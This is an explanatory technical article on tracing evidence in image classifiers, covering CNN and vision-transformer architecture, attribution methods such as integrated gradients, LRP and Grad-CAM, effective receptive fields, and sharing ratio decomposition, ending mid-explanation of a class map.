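# Tracing how image classifiers assemble evidence: receptive fields, sharing ratios and concept graphs in CNNs and vision transformers

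## How image classifiers work and what tracing their evidence means

An image classifier takes the pixel values of an image and returns one score for each category on a fixed list. Most research in this area uses ImageNet, a collection of labelled photographs with 1,000 categories. Modern classifiers are neural networks, which are stacks of layers that each use weights learned in training to turn one array of numbers into another. Given a photograph of a house finch, a small songbird, a good network gives "house finch" the highest score, but the scores don't explain why. Tracing the evidence means working back from that score through the layers to find out which pixels contributed to it, what the numbers in between represent, and how each layer's numbers came from those of the previous layer.

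### Convolutional networks

A colour image of 224×224 pixels enters the network as three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional layer slides small filters over these grids. *Very Deep Convolutional Networks for Large-Scale Image Recognition* (Simonyan and Zisserman, 2014) introduced the network now known as VGG16, whose filters cover 3×3 positions. A filter in its first layer has 27 weights (3×3 positions times three colours). At every position, the filter multiplies the 27 numbers beneath it by these weights and adds up the products. The sums form a new grid, called a feature map or channel. The first layer has 64 filters, so it produces 64 channels, and each filter in the second layer spans all of them.

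A ReLU follows each convolution and replaces negative numbers with zero. Without a non-linear step like this, the whole stack would be equivalent to a single linear operation. VGG16 also applies max-pooling at five points, keeping only the largest number in each 2×2 window, which halves the width and height of the map. As the maps shrink from 224×224 to 7×7, the number of channels grows from 64 to 512, and each number depends on a larger region of the image. Three fully connected layers, in which every output depends on every input, turn the last maps into 1,000 scores.

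Adding layers to a plain network stops improving its accuracy at some depth. He, Zhang and colleagues (2015), in *Deep Residual Learning for Image Recognition*, found that a plain 34-layer network made more errors on ImageNet than an 18-layer one (28.54% against 27.94%). It also did worse on its own training images, which rules out overfitting as the cause. They addressed this with residual connections, which add a block's input $x$ to the output $F(x)$ of its layers, so that $y = F(x) + x$. These shortcuts reduced the 34-layer network's error to 25.03%. ResNet50, from the same work, has 16 such blocks and ends with 2,048 feature maps, each measuring 7×7. The network averages each map into one number, and a single linear layer turns the averages into class scores. Content reaches a block's output through both the convolutions and the shortcut, so tracing only the convolutions misses whatever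 the shortcut carries.

The raw class scores are called logits. A softmax function, $p_c = e^{y_c} / \sum_k e^{y_k}$, converts them into probabilities. Attribution usually starts from the logit, since the probability of "house finch" can rise just because another bird's logit has fallen.

### Vision transformers

*An Image is Worth 16x16 Words* (Dosovitskiy, Beyer and colleagues, 2020) applies the transformer, an architecture from language processing, to images with as few changes as possible. Its vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image of $H \times W$ pixels into $N = HW/P^2$ square patches of side $P$, so a 224×224 image with 16×16 patches gives 196. A learned linear map turns each patch into a vector called a token, with 768 entries in ViT-Base. The model adds a learned position embedding to each token because nothing else encodes where the patch was in the image. It also adds a class token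 at the start of the sequence. This token has the same learned initial values for every image, and after the last layer the classifier computes the logits from it alone.

Each of the 12 layers of ViT-Base then updates the tokens in two steps:

$$z'_\ell = \mathrm{MSA}(\mathrm{LN}(z_{\ell-1})) + z_{\ell-1}, \qquad z_\ell = \mathrm{MLP}(\mathrm{LN}(z'_\ell)) + z'_\ell$$

LN is a normalisation, and MLP is a small two-layer network that processes each token separately. The added terms are residual connections, as in ResNet50. MSA is multi-head self-attention, the only step in which tokens exchange content. Each attention head computes a query vector $q_i$, a key vector $k_i$ and a value vector from every token $i$. The weight that token $i$ gives to token $j$ is the softmax over $j$ of $q_i \cdot k_j / \sqrt{d}$, where $d$ is the length of the query vector. The head's output for token $i$ is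 the sum of all the value vectors, weighted this way.

Attention differs from convolution in two ways that matter for tracing. First, a convolutional filter applies the same weights to every image, whereas attention weights depend on the image, so both the route and the content change from one photograph to the next. Second, attention has no built-in preference for nearby patches. *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?* (Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues, 2021) measured the average distance over which each head draws content, using 5,000 images, and found both short-range and long-range heads in the lowest layers of ViTs trained on a very large dataset. In ViTs trained only on ImageNet, the early layers did not learn to attend locally. A token that starts as the finch's head can therefore hold content from the far side of the picture after a single layer. Tokens still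 keep information about their position, since the paper found that patch tokens in the final block were most similar to the image patch at their own location.

### The pointwise feature vector

*Respect the Model* (Han, Kim and Kwak, 2024) proposes the pointwise feature vector (PFV) as a unit of analysis for convolutional networks. A PFV contains all channel activations at one spatial position of one layer. For position $p$ in layer $l$ with $C_l$ channels, it is $v_p^l \in \mathbb{R}^{C_l}$. The last feature maps of ResNet50 consist of 49 PFVs with 2,048 entries each. All entries of one PFV depend on the same region of the image, so a single pixel map can describe the whole vector. *From Local to Global to Mechanistic* (Kim, Han and Kwak, 2026) extends the definition to ViTs by counting every token as a PFV. ViT-Base then has 197 PFVs per layer, made up of 196 that start from image patches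 and the class token, which does not start from any part of the image.

Kim and colleagues use the vector rather than the single neuron (one channel at one position) because they reject the older assumption that each channel has its own meaning. They give two reasons, which they treat as established in earlier work. Single neurons are often polysemantic, meaning that they respond to several unrelated things. The likely cause is superposition, in which a network represents more features than it has channels, so features correspond to directions in the activation space and seldom line up with any one channel.

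As a toy example, suppose a layer has two channels and represents three features: red plumage as (1, 0), wire mesh as (0, 1) and twigs as (0.7, 0.7). The first channel is active for both plumage and twigs, so its value alone cannot distinguish them, but the two channels' values together can. However, plumage and mesh together at moderate strength also give (0.7, 0.7), so reading that vector as twigs is safe only if plumage and mesh rarely occur at the same position. Reading vectors instead of single neurons removes one ambiguity but still requires splitting each vector into the features it combines.

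### Basic attribution tools

Attribution means scoring how much each input, or each internal component, contributed to a chosen output. The simplest score is the gradient, $\partial y_c / \partial x_i$, which measures how much the logit of class $c$ would change if pixel $i$ changed slightly. This sensitivity is different from the pixel's contribution. Gradient maps for different classes also tend to look alike. The *Grad-CAM* paper (Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues, 2016) shows that guided backpropagation, a refined gradient method, produces nearly identical maps for a cat and a dog in the same picture.

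Gradient times input, $x_i \cdot \partial y_c / \partial x_i$, is based on linear models, where a coefficient times its feature value is exactly that feature's contribution to the output. Deep networks are not linear, so the method can give badly wrong attributions. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, give the example of a one-variable network, $f(x) = 1 - \mathrm{ReLU}(1 - x)$. Its output rises from 0 to 1 between $x = 0$ and $x = 2$, but the function is flat from $x = 1$ onwards, so the gradient and the attribution are both zero at $x = 2$.

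Their own method, integrated gradients, repairs this by adding up gradients along a straight path from a reference input $x'$, for images usually a black one, to the actual input $x$:

$$\mathrm{IG}_i(x) = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 \frac{\partial F(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}\, d\alpha$$

In the toy network, with $x' = 0$, the gradient is 1 on the first half of the path and 0 on the second, so the integral is ½ and the attribution is 2 × ½ = 1, the full change in output. In general, the attributions sum to $F(x) - F(x')$, a property called completeness. The scores also depend on the choice of reference input. A pixel that equals its reference value scores zero even if the network relies on it, so with a black reference the finch's black eye can never count as evidence.

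The choice of path also matters. Other paths preserve completeness, as *Using the Path of Least Resistance to Explain Deep Networks* (2025) notes, but they can divide the credit differently. For example, let $F = \min(x_1, x_2)$, with reference (0, 0) and input (1, 3). Integrated gradients gives all the credit to $x_1$, while averaging over the two orders in which the inputs can be switched on gives each input half. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that preferring either answer is somewhat subjective. They also claimed that integrated gradients is the only path method that treats symmetric inputs alike. In *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method*, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn (2023) report that others have since found counterexamples to the original uniqueness claims, and they supply further axioms that do single the method out.

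Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts with the output score and hands it down one layer at a time. Bach, Binder and colleagues (2015), in *On Pixel-Wise Explanations for Non-Linear Classifier Decisions by Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, require that the total relevance stay the same from layer to layer. A natural rule gives neuron $i$ a part of the relevance $R_k$ of neuron $k$ in proportion to what it fed into $k$:

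$$R_{i \leftarrow k} = R_k \, \frac{a_i w_{ik}}{\sum_h a_h w_{hk}}$$

Here $a_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$ and $w_{ik}$ is the weight between the two neurons. When positive and negative inputs nearly cancel, the denominator approaches zero and the shares become very large in magnitude. A common variant, which *Resolving challenges in deep learning-based analyses of histopathological images using explanation methods* uses for fully connected layers, therefore adds a small constant to the denominator, with the same sign as the sum. Bach and colleagues stress that LRP is a set of constraints, and that very different rules satisfy them, including some that make little sense. Sundararajan and colleagues object that two networks which compute the same function with different weights can receive different LRP scores. That is a defect for someone who cares only about inputs and outputs, but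 much less clearly so for someone who wants to know how a particular network assembles its score, because that depends on the implementation.

Grad-CAM stops at a late convolutional layer instead of going down to the pixels. Selvaraju and colleagues average the gradient of the logit over all $Z$ positions of channel $k$, and use the result to weight that channel's feature map $A^k$:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{i,j} \frac{\partial y^c}{\partial A^k_{ij}}, \qquad L^c = \mathrm{ReLU}\Big(\sum_k \alpha_k^c A^k\Big)$$

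The result is a coarse map, 14×14 for VGG16 and 7×7 for the last layer of ResNet50, which software then enlarges to the size of the image. The map separates the cat from the dog well. In ResNet50, only averaging and one linear layer follow this layer, so the sum inside the ReLU, added up over the 49 positions, equals the logit apart from a constant. The enlargement is the weak point because it assumes that the evidence for each PFV lies at the same position in the image, when a PFV in the last layer can depend on most of the photograph.

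### Three questions and the order of the work

Kim and colleagues separate three questions: where in the image the evidence lies, what a layer encodes consistently across many images, and how a layer's content arises from that of an earlier layer. A heat map over the house finch shows only where the evidence lies. It can mark the breast without indicating whether the network used the colour, shape or texture of the feathers.

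1. Run the photograph through the network, store the PFVs of every layer, and choose the logit to explain.
2. For each PFV, find the pixels behind it. In a convolutional network Kim and colleagues do this by working out what share of each PFV comes from each PFV of the preceding layer; in a ViT they use a form of LRP adapted to attention.
3. Weight the pixel maps of the last layer's PFVs by their contribution to the logit and add them up. This yields one map of the evidence for "house finch".
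4. Collect PFVs from many other images and look for directions that recur. Kim and colleagues take one PFV per image, 50,000 for each layer, and favour positions that contributed to the output, so that sky and grass do not swamp the sample.
5. Give each recurring direction, or concept, a meaning by inspecting the pixels that drive it.
6. Go back to the finch, express its PFVs as combinations of concepts, and score how much each concept contributes to concepts in later layers. The scores become the edges of a concept graph.
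7. Add or remove the supposedly important parts and check that the output responds accordingly.

In Kim and colleagues' graph for ResNet50, a "red" concept in a low layer feeds a "bird chest" concept in a higher layer. The red concept matters a good deal for the class "house finch", although red covers little of a mostly grey image. Because the steps depend on one another, wrong pixel maps in step 2 lead to wrong concept labels in step 5, and a graph with wrong labels can still look sensible.

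### Faithfulness and plausibility

An explanation is faithful to the degree that it matches what the model computed, and plausible to the degree that it looks right to a person. A map that highlights a finch's red breast is plausible, but it is unfaithful if the network relied on the bird feeder in the background.

Selvaraju and colleagues describe a case in which Grad-CAM maps helped uncover a bias in the training data. They trained VGG16 to tell doctors from nurses on pictures from an image search. The maps highlighted faces and hairstyles, where one might have expected clothing or instruments. In the training pictures, 78% of the doctors turned out to be men and 93% of the nurses women. After they added female doctors and male nurses, accuracy on a more balanced test set rose from 82% to 90%. This gain is consistent with the maps, but balancing the data would probably have helped whatever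 the maps had shown.

Studies with human viewers mostly measure how well people can read a map, which doesn't establish whether the map is faithful to the network. Selvaraju and colleagues asked 43 online workers to name the category that a map depicted. The workers were right in 61.23% of cases with a sharpened version of Grad-CAM and in 44.44% with guided backpropagation. To test faithfulness, the same team masked patches of the image and compared the maps with the resulting drop in score. Grad-CAM's rank correlation with that drop was 0.254, which is low but higher than guided backpropagation's 0.168.

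Masking is an imperfect test of which pixels are evidence. Sundararajan and colleagues point out that an image with altered pixels may look unlike anything in the training data, so the score can fall because the image is unfamiliar rather than because evidence was removed. Comparing attributions with human-drawn boxes around the object is also imperfect, because context can be real evidence, like the leaf under a cabbage butterfly in one of their examples. Every empirical test they could think of failed to separate errors caused by the altered data, the model and the attribution method.

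## Measuring which pixels a unit depends on

It helps to know which pixels could affect a PFV before tracing which ones contributed to it. In a convolutional network, the arrangement of the layers determines which pixels can affect the PFV, and some of those pixels have far more influence than others.

### The theoretical receptive field

The theoretical receptive field is the largest region of the image that could affect a unit, meaning one channel at one position. It depends only on the architecture, so anyone can work it out without running the network. Suppose the filters of layer $l$ are $k_l$ positions wide and move $s_l$ positions at a time, a distance known as the stride. The width of the field in pixels is then

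$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1} s_i, \qquad r_0 = 1$$

The product of the earlier layers' strides is the distance in pixels between neighbouring positions of the preceding layer. In a stack of three 3×3 convolutions with stride 1, this distance is 1, so each layer adds 2 pixels to the width of the receptive field, which grows from 1 to 3, 5 and then 7. Units in the third layer therefore have a 7×7 receptive field.

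Strides make the field grow much faster. ResNet50 starts with a 7×7 convolution and a 3×3 max-pooling step, both with stride 2. These widen the field from 1 pixel to 7 and then to 11. Neighbouring positions are then 4 pixels apart, so a 3×3 filter at this depth adds 8 pixels to the width. At the end of the network, where positions are 32 pixels apart, a 3×3 filter adds 64.

In deeper layers, the receptive field becomes wider than the image. The supplement to *Visual Concept Connectome (VCC)*, a method for building concept graphs, lists widths of 43, 99, 211 and 435 pixels for four layers of ResNet50, while the usual input is 224 pixels wide. The recursion gives these four widths for the smaller ResNet18, but 35, 91, 267 and 427 for the common torchvision version of ResNet50, so the supplement probably mislabels ResNet18 as ResNet50. *Dead Pixel Test Using Effective Receptive Field* (Kim,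 Choi and colleagues, 2021) also reports 435 for ResNet18 and 427 for ResNet50.

With either number, the theoretical field rules out almost no pixels at the last layer. If the width is 427, even the unit in the top left corner can depend on everything except the last 10 rows and columns of the image. The theoretical field is even less useful for a ViT, because a token can take content from any patch in the first attention step. The supplement gives the ViT's field as the full 224 pixels at every layer it lists.

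### Why influence concentrates at the centre

Pixels inside the theoretical field don't all influence the unit equally. *Understanding the Effective Receptive Field in Deep Convolutional Neural Networks* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2017) defines the effective receptive field (ERF) as the region of pixels with a non-negligible impact on the unit, and measures the impact of pixel $x_{i,j}$ on the unit $y$ by the derivative $\partial y / \partial x_{i,j}$.

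Their simplest case is a stack of convolutions with stride 1, one channel per layer, no ReLU and all weights equal to one. A square filter of ones is the product of a horizontal and a vertical filter, so one dimension is enough for the derivation. Put a gradient of 1 on the output unit and 0 everywhere else, then go back through the layers. With filters three positions wide, the 1 spreads as follows:

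- after one layer: 1, 1, 1
- after two layers: 1, 2, 3, 2, 1
- after three layers: 1, 3, 6, 7, 6, 3, 1

Each number counts the paths from a pixel to the output unit. In the two-dimensional 7×7 field, the central pixel has 7 × 7 = 49 of the 729 paths, and each corner pixel has one.

If every filter is divided by the sum of its weights, each step back through a layer works like a random step to the left, to the right or nowhere, with probability ⅓ each. A pixel's share of the influence is the probability that $n$ such steps add up to its distance from the centre. By the central limit theorem, the sum of many independent steps tends to a Gaussian, and its variance is the sum of the single variances. A uniform step over $k$ positions has variance $(k^2-1)/12$, which gives

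$$\sigma = \sqrt{\frac{n(k^2 - 1)}{12}}$$

For 20 layers of 3×3 filters, the theoretical receptive field is 1 + 20 × 2 = 41 pixels wide, and the standard deviation of the influence is √(20 × 8/12) ≈ 3.7 pixels. A 15×15 square in the middle covers 13% of the theoretical field and holds about 92% of the influence. With 80 layers, the theoretical width rises to 161 pixels, but the standard deviation only doubles, to 7.3. For $n$ layers, the width of the effective receptive field (ERF) grows as $\sqrt{n}$ and the theoretical width grows as $n$, so the ERF's share of the theoretical width shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$.

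Equal weights are unrealistic, but the argument also holds under some weaker assumptions. Unequal positive weights only change the variance of a step. If the weights are random with mean zero, the expected gradient is zero at every pixel, but its variance spreads back through the layers just as the gradient itself does in the equal-weight case. The Gaussian then describes how large the gradient typically is. Luo and colleagues have no proof for fixed filters with negative weights, though they found that the results held reasonably well in practice. In their simulations with 3×3 filters, log-log fits against the number of layers gave a slope of 0.56 for the size of the ERF and −0.43 for its share of the theoretical width, compared with the predicted 0.5 and −0.5.

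The Gaussian shape also depends on overlapping windows. *How Deep Convolutional Neural Networks Lose Spatial Information with Training* (Tomasini, Petrini and colleagues, 2022) analyses an idealised network with equal weights, whose filters are two positions wide and move two positions at a time. The windows never overlap, so each pixel has a single path to the output. After $k$ layers the field is $2^k$ pixels wide and every pixel in it counts equally. Real classifiers lie between the two cases, with long runs of overlapping filters and a few strided layers. Luo and colleagues found that replacing 3 of 15 ordinary convolutions with stride-2 ones enlarged the ERF considerably.

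### What ReLU, shortcuts and training change

During backpropagation, a ReLU blocks the gradient wherever its input was negative. Luo and colleagues assume that activations are symmetric around zero and that the blocking is independent of the weights. Under these assumptions, each layer multiplies the gradient's variance by a constant without changing its shape. In their simulations, ERFs were a little less Gaussian with ReLU. A single run can also produce a blank result, because no gradient passes through the chosen output unit when its activation is zero.

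Residual connections make the effective receptive field (ERF) smaller because a shortcut passes the gradient back to the same position, which amounts to a step of length zero in the random walk.

Training, by contrast, enlarges the ERF. Luo and colleagues trained a ResNet with 17 residual blocks on CIFAR-10, whose images are 32×32 pixels. The network's theoretical field was 74×74, but its ERF still did not fill the image after growing considerably during training. In a second ResNet, which labels every region of a street scene, the theoretical width was 505 pixels, and the diameter of the ERF grew from about 100 to about 150. Training also makes many filters smoother. When Tomasini and colleagues trained a VGG network on ImageNet, the weights within a filter became more alike in every layer except the first, which brings trained networks somewhat closer to the equal-weight model.

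The square-root law fails for trained ResNets of increasing depth. Kim, Choi and colleagues used photographs of birds to measure the ERF of the last 7×7 feature map in networks trained on ImageNet, then fitted a Gaussian to each result.

| Network | Theoretical width (pixels) | Fitted standard deviation, horizontal and vertical (pixels) |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet18 | 435 | 77, 74 |
| ResNet34 | 899 | 96, 97 |
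| ResNet50 | 427 | 65, 62 |
| ResNet101 | 971 | 60, 61 |
| ResNet152 | 1,451 | 61, 59 |

From ResNet50 to ResNet152, the theoretical width more than triples, but the ERF doesn't grow at all. The repeated-averaging model predicts that it should grow. If one ignores the shortcuts, multiplies each layer's variance by the squared pixel distance between the positions it reads, and sums the results, the standard deviation comes to about 51 pixels for ResNet50 and 89 for ResNet152. The edge of the image may hide some of the growth, because a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 60 already spans the full 224 pixels within two standard deviations of its centre. It can't explain everything, because ResNet34 reached 96 on images of the same size. The shortcuts are a plausible cause, since a deeper ResNet gives the gradient more chances to skip a convolution, but this experiment doesn't isolate their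 effect.

Kim, Choi and colleagues also fine-tuned the networks on Caltech-101 and measured them again. ResNet34's standard deviations fell to 78 and 82 pixels, while its theoretical width stayed at 899. An ERF therefore depends on the trained weights and the images, so two networks with the same architecture can have different ERFs.

### Measuring an ERF step by step

The procedure needs only ordinary backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients during training.

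1. Choose a layer and a position near the centre of its feature map. Kim, Choi and colleagues take position (4, 4) of a 7×7 map and average all its channels into one number.
2. Set the gradient of that number to 1 and the gradient at every other position to 0, and backpropagate to the pixels.
3. Combine the three colour values of each pixel by averaging or adding them.
4. Remove the signs, either by setting negative gradients to zero or by taking absolute values.
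5. Repeat for many images and average the maps.
6. Express the spread of the average map as a single number.

Each step involves a choice that can change the resulting map. A position near the border has part of its field outside the image, so its ERF is lopsided. If the channels are averaged first, two that respond to the same pixel in opposite ways can cancel out. Averaging over colours can cause the same problem. A unit that responds to red minus green has a gradient of +1 for red and −1 for green, which average to zero, so the map would show no dependence on a pixel that the unit depends on strongly.

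Handling the signs in step 4 matters most, and it has to happen before the gradients are averaged across images, because otherwise positive and negative gradients would largely cancel. Positive gradients show where a brighter pixel would raise the unit's activation, and absolute gradients show where a change in either direction would affect it. If a bright spot excites a unit and a bright surround suppresses it, the positive map contains only the spot, while the absolute map contains both and so looks wider. Kim, Choi and colleagues recommend processing one image at a time, because it is hard to treat each image's gradient separately when the software processes many at once.

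The map from a single image is sparse, and averaging over many images gives a fuller one. The result depends on the images used. Luo and colleagues fed their artificial networks random inputs, while other groups use between a few dozen and 50,000 photographs.

Receptive field sizes from different papers are hard to compare because the papers define size differently. Luo and colleagues use one standard deviation in their theory, but in their simulations they count the pixels whose value exceeds 4.55% of the value at the centre and take the square root of the count. They describe this threshold as two standard deviations, but a Gaussian falls to 4.55% of its peak at about 2.5 standard deviations. Another option is to fit a Gaussian, which loses any structure that isn't Gaussian.

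Kim, Choi and colleagues found a checkerboard of strong and weak pixels inside the ERF of trained ResNets, and traced it to filters of odd width with stride 2. When a 3×3 window moves two positions at a time, neighbouring windows share one row or column, so some positions fall in more windows than others. These differences multiply over several layers. The pattern disappeared when the team enlarged the filters to even widths by adding a row and a column of zeros, then fine-tuned the networks. Accuracy on Caltech-101 went down, so the pattern does little harm to ordinary classification. Gradient maps of ResNets are still likely to show a fine grid unrelated to the content of the photograph.

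### Growth through ResNet50

Lee, Lee and Kang (2026), in *Context-Guided Semantic Alignment for Feature Fusion Networks*, measured how much the ERF of ResNet50 grows across its four stages, each a group of residual blocks that work at the same resolution. They used the 5,000 validation images of COCO, which show everyday scenes. For each image, they took absolute gradients from the central position at the end of each stage and computed the standard deviation of the resulting map. They then averaged the standard deviations over all images. The ERF grew by an average factor of 2.29 from one stage to the next.

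Lee and colleagues compare this growth factor of 2.29 with the stride of 2 between stages and treat the two as closely matching. They needed the comparison to decide how coarsely to sample the features of one stage before combining them with those of the next in an object detector. The strides seem to account for most of the growth, although 2.29 is a mean over three steps, which may differ. The theoretical widths of 35, 91, 267 and 427 pixels, for example, grow by factors of 2.6, 2.9 and 1.6.

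They also measured the spread of each image's map separately, whereas Kim, Choi and colleagues averaged the maps first and then measured the spread. This matters if the centre of influence shifts from image to image, because the averaged map is then wider than a typical single map.

### Vision transformers compared with ResNets

Only measurement can show how far across the image a ViT token's dependence extends. Raghu and colleagues computed effective receptive fields (ERFs) for ResNets and ViTs from absolute gradients at the central position, averaged over channels and 32 random images. The ResNets' ERFs were highly local and grew gradually. The ViTs' ERFs were already larger than the ResNets' in the lower layers and became much more global about halfway up the network.

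Even so, the ViT maps kept a strong peak at the token's own patch. The peak comes largely from the residual connection, which adds the token's old vector to the attention output and so gives the gradient a direct route back to the same patch. When Raghu and colleagues took the gradient of the attention output alone, before the addition, the central patch mattered far less. That map shows only where the attention output's content came from. A PFV in a ViT is the complete token, so the relevant map for tracing it is the one taken after the addition, which also includes what the token already held.

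The shortcut's contribution varies with depth. Raghu and colleagues divided the length of the vector arriving through the shortcut by the length of the vector that the attention or MLP step adds. This ratio was higher in the ViT than in ResNet50 throughout. For patch tokens it was fairly low in the first half of the network and high in the second, so the later layers mostly pass on what these tokens already contain. The class token showed the opposite pattern, changing little in the first half and taking in most of its new content in the second. Its ERF would therefore look very different from that of a patch token at the same depth, and the class token has no patch of its own on which to centre the map.

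*VisionHOPE* (Peng, Zhang and colleagues, September 2026) compares ResNet50, the vision transformer DeiT-S, and three newer models that replace ordinary attention with other ways of exchanging content, one of them the paper's own. Peng and colleagues enlarged the input to 512×512 pixels, summed the positive activations of the central 2×2 features after the second block, kept the positive gradients and averaged over 50,000 ImageNet images. ResNet50 had a localised field. DeiT-S's field was also concentrated around the centre, even though its tokens had already passed through attention twice. Vim-S, which scans the patches in sequence, had a strongly directional field. Peng and colleagues' own model had the broadest field, which they take as a sign of stronger global perception.

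The comparison is by eye and covers only one early point in each network. A broad field there means that small changes to distant pixels would affect the central features, but it doesn't show that the model uses those pixels well. Kim, Choi and colleagues had already found that neither the theoretical nor the effective field predicts accuracy among ResNets and their variants. For example, ResNet152 and a wider version of ResNet50 both classify about 78% of ImageNet images correctly, although their theoretical fields span 1,451 and 427 pixels respectively.

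ViTs also have to learn the widening of their fields, which a convolutional network gets from its architecture. Pandey, Wood and Wood (2026), in *Transformers Self-Organize Like Newborn Visual Systems When Trained in Prenatal Worlds*, trained ViTs with four to six layers on up to 160,000 simulated images of retinal waves, the bursts of activity that cross the retina before birth. They computed absolute gradients for a central group of tokens, scaled each map $g$ to sum to 1 and took its spatial variance, where $(\bar{i}, \bar{j})$ is the map's centre of mass:

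$$\mathrm{Var} = \sum_{i,j} \left[(i - \bar{i})^2 + (j - \bar{j})^2\right] g_{i,j}$$

The variance hardly increased from layer to layer in untrained networks, but it did increase after training, and more so with more training images. When Pandey and colleagues shuffled the order of the frames, the increase nearly vanished. The training objective relied on neighbouring frames resembling each other, so the shuffled sequence gave the networks little to learn. The models were very small and were tested on 29 views of a single rotating object, so the exact pattern may not carry over to ViT-Base. The results do show that counting a ViT's layers is not a substitute for measuring its ERF.

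### From an average field to a single image

The ERF has two limits for tracing evidence. The first is that it is averaged over many images. The central PFV in the last layer of ResNet50 has the same ERF, a broad blob in the middle of the frame, whether the photograph contains a house finch or a bus. If the finch sits at the left edge in front of a plain sky, that PFV may get most of its content from the left edge, but the averaged map cannot show this. Kim, Choi and colleagues average because a single map depends so much on its image. That dependence is noise for someone studying an architecture, but someone explaining one prediction needs to see it.

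The other limit is that the gradient measures how sensitive the unit is to a pixel, not how much the pixel contributes to the unit's output, and the two can differ widely. Suppose a unit computes $y = 0.1\,x_1 + 2\,x_2$ for two pixels with values $x_1 = 50$ and $x_2 = 0$. The gradient is 20 times larger for the second pixel, but the whole output of 5 comes from the first. Using the gradient map of a single image would therefore remove the first limit but not the second.

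The effective receptive field (ERF) averages a feature's sensitivity to each pixel over many images. The instance-specific ERF (iERF) instead maps how much each pixel of one image contributed to one feature. Kim, Han and Kwak compute such maps for pointwise feature vectors (PFVs). Averaging iERFs over many images would not reproduce the ERF, because a pixel's contribution to a feature is different from the feature's sensitivity to that pixel. For 50,000 photographs, the central PFV of ResNet50 has a single ERF but 50,000 iERFs, some of which may lie mostly outside the centre of the image.

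## Dividing a feature vector among its sources

Between ReLUs, a convolutional network mostly multiplies by weights and adds. A PFV just before a ReLU is therefore a sum of vectors, each from one position in the preceding layer. Sharing ratio decomposition (SRD), which Han and colleagues introduced together with the PFV, converts each of these vectors into a share of the whole. Multiplying the shares layer by layer back to the pixels gives the PFV's iERF.

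### One step back through the network

Suppose a 3×3 convolution computes the PFV $v_j$ from nine PFVs of the preceding layer. The filter weights for each source position $i$ form a matrix $\omega_{i \to j}$, and that position adds the partial vector $\hat{v}_{i \to j} = \omega_{i \to j} v_i$. Biases aside, the nine partial vectors add up to $v_j$ exactly. The sharing ratio of source $i$ is the inner product of its partial vector with the whole, divided by the squared length of the whole:

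$$\mu_{i \to j} = \frac{\langle \hat{v}_{i \to j},\, v_j \rangle}{\|v_j\|^2}$$

An inner product multiplies two vectors channel by channel and adds up the results. The inner products of all the partial vectors with $v_j$ add up to the inner product of $v_j$ with itself, which is its squared length, so the ratios sum to 1.

For example, let three sources in a two-channel layer contribute (2, 0), (1, 2) and (0, −1). The PFV is (3, 1), and its squared length is 10.

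| Partial vector | Inner product with (3, 1) | Sharing ratio | Length relative to the whole | Cosine of the angle to the whole |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 0) | 6 | 0.6 | 0.63 | 0.95 |
| (1, 2) | 5 | 0.5 | 0.71 | 0.71 |
| (0, −1) | −1 | −0.1 | 0.32 | −0.32 |

The second partial vector is the longest, but the first has a larger ratio because its direction is closer to that of the total. The third has a component opposite to the total, so its ratio is negative.

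Each ratio is the product of the last two columns. *Why bother with geometry?* (2023), which splits up the vectors inside transformers, reports length and direction as separate numbers. Combining them into one ratio loses information. If two sources contribute (1, −3) and (2, 4), the total is again (3, 1), but the ratios are 0 and 1. The first source's ratio is 0 because its vector is at a right angle to the total, even though removing it would change the PFV from (3, 1) to (2, 4).

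The ratios can also fall far outside the range from 0 to 1. Partial vectors of (10, 0) and (−9, 0) sum to (1, 0) and get ratios of 10 and −9.

Before SRD, *How to Dissect a Muppet* (2022) used the same normalised inner product to measure how much each of four terms contributes to the vectors of BERT, a language model. SRD applies it to positions in an image and chains the results through the layers.

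### Biases, pooling and shortcuts

A convolution also adds a bias, a learned constant for each output channel, which doesn't belong to any source position. SRD divides the bias vector $b$ among the sources in proportion to the lengths of their PFVs:

$$\hat{v}_{i \to j} = \omega_{i \to j} v_i + b\, \frac{\|v_i\|}{\sum_k \|v_k\|}$$

If two sources have lengths 3 and 1, the first gets three quarters of the bias. This convention keeps the sum of the ratios at 1, but nothing in the network divides $b$ this way.

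The convention can matter a lot. *Measuring and improving the quality of visual explanations* (2020) points out that a ReLU network can pass a number through unchanged by adding a large constant before the ReLU and subtracting it afterwards. The constant has no effect on the output, but in SRD it would dominate the PFV and pull every ratio towards the source's relative length, whatever the weights were. The paper also reports that when ResNet50 was retrained without biases, its attributions added up to the class score at every layer, whereas in the ordinary network they differed greatly from the score.

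Average pooling divides each PFV by the number of positions in the window. Max-pooling takes the largest value in each channel separately, so SRD records which PFV supplied each maximum and sets the other entries to zero. If a window contains (3, 1) and (2, 5), the output is (3, 5), and the partial vectors are (3, 0) and (0, 5). Batch normalisation, a step in ResNets that rescales and shifts each channel, acts on one PFV at a time, so SRD applies the same scaling and shift to that PFV. Where several steps lie between two ReLUs, SRD composes them along every path.

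SRD needs no special rule for residual connections. The last convolution in a ResNet50 block covers a single position, so the PFV after the addition is the sum of two partial vectors from the same position, one from the convolutions and one from the shortcut. SRD takes the inner product of each with the sum. If the shortcut contributes (2, 0) to a total of (3, 1), 60% of the PFV comes from the block's input.

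### From single pixels to a class map

The iERF of a pixel is a map with 1 at that pixel and 0 everywhere else. The iERF of any later PFV is the weighted sum of its sources' iERFs:

$$\mathrm{iERF}_j = \sum_i \mu_{i \to j}\, \mathrm{iERF}_i$$

If the three sources in the table are pixels, the iERF of (3, 1) has the values 0.6, 0.5 and −0.1 at those pixels. If a PFV in the next layer takes half of its content from (3, 1), then (3, 1) contributes 0.3, 0.25 and −0.05 to that PFV's iERF. The full iERF is the sum of the contributions from all the PFV's sources, which at a residual connection come from two earlier layers.

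At the last layer, each position $i$ needs a weight for the class $c$. Han and colleagues start from the Grad-CAM score $\Phi_i^c$, which is the PFV's channels weighted by the averaged gradients of the logit. They then subtract the mean score over all $K$ classes and set negative results to zero:

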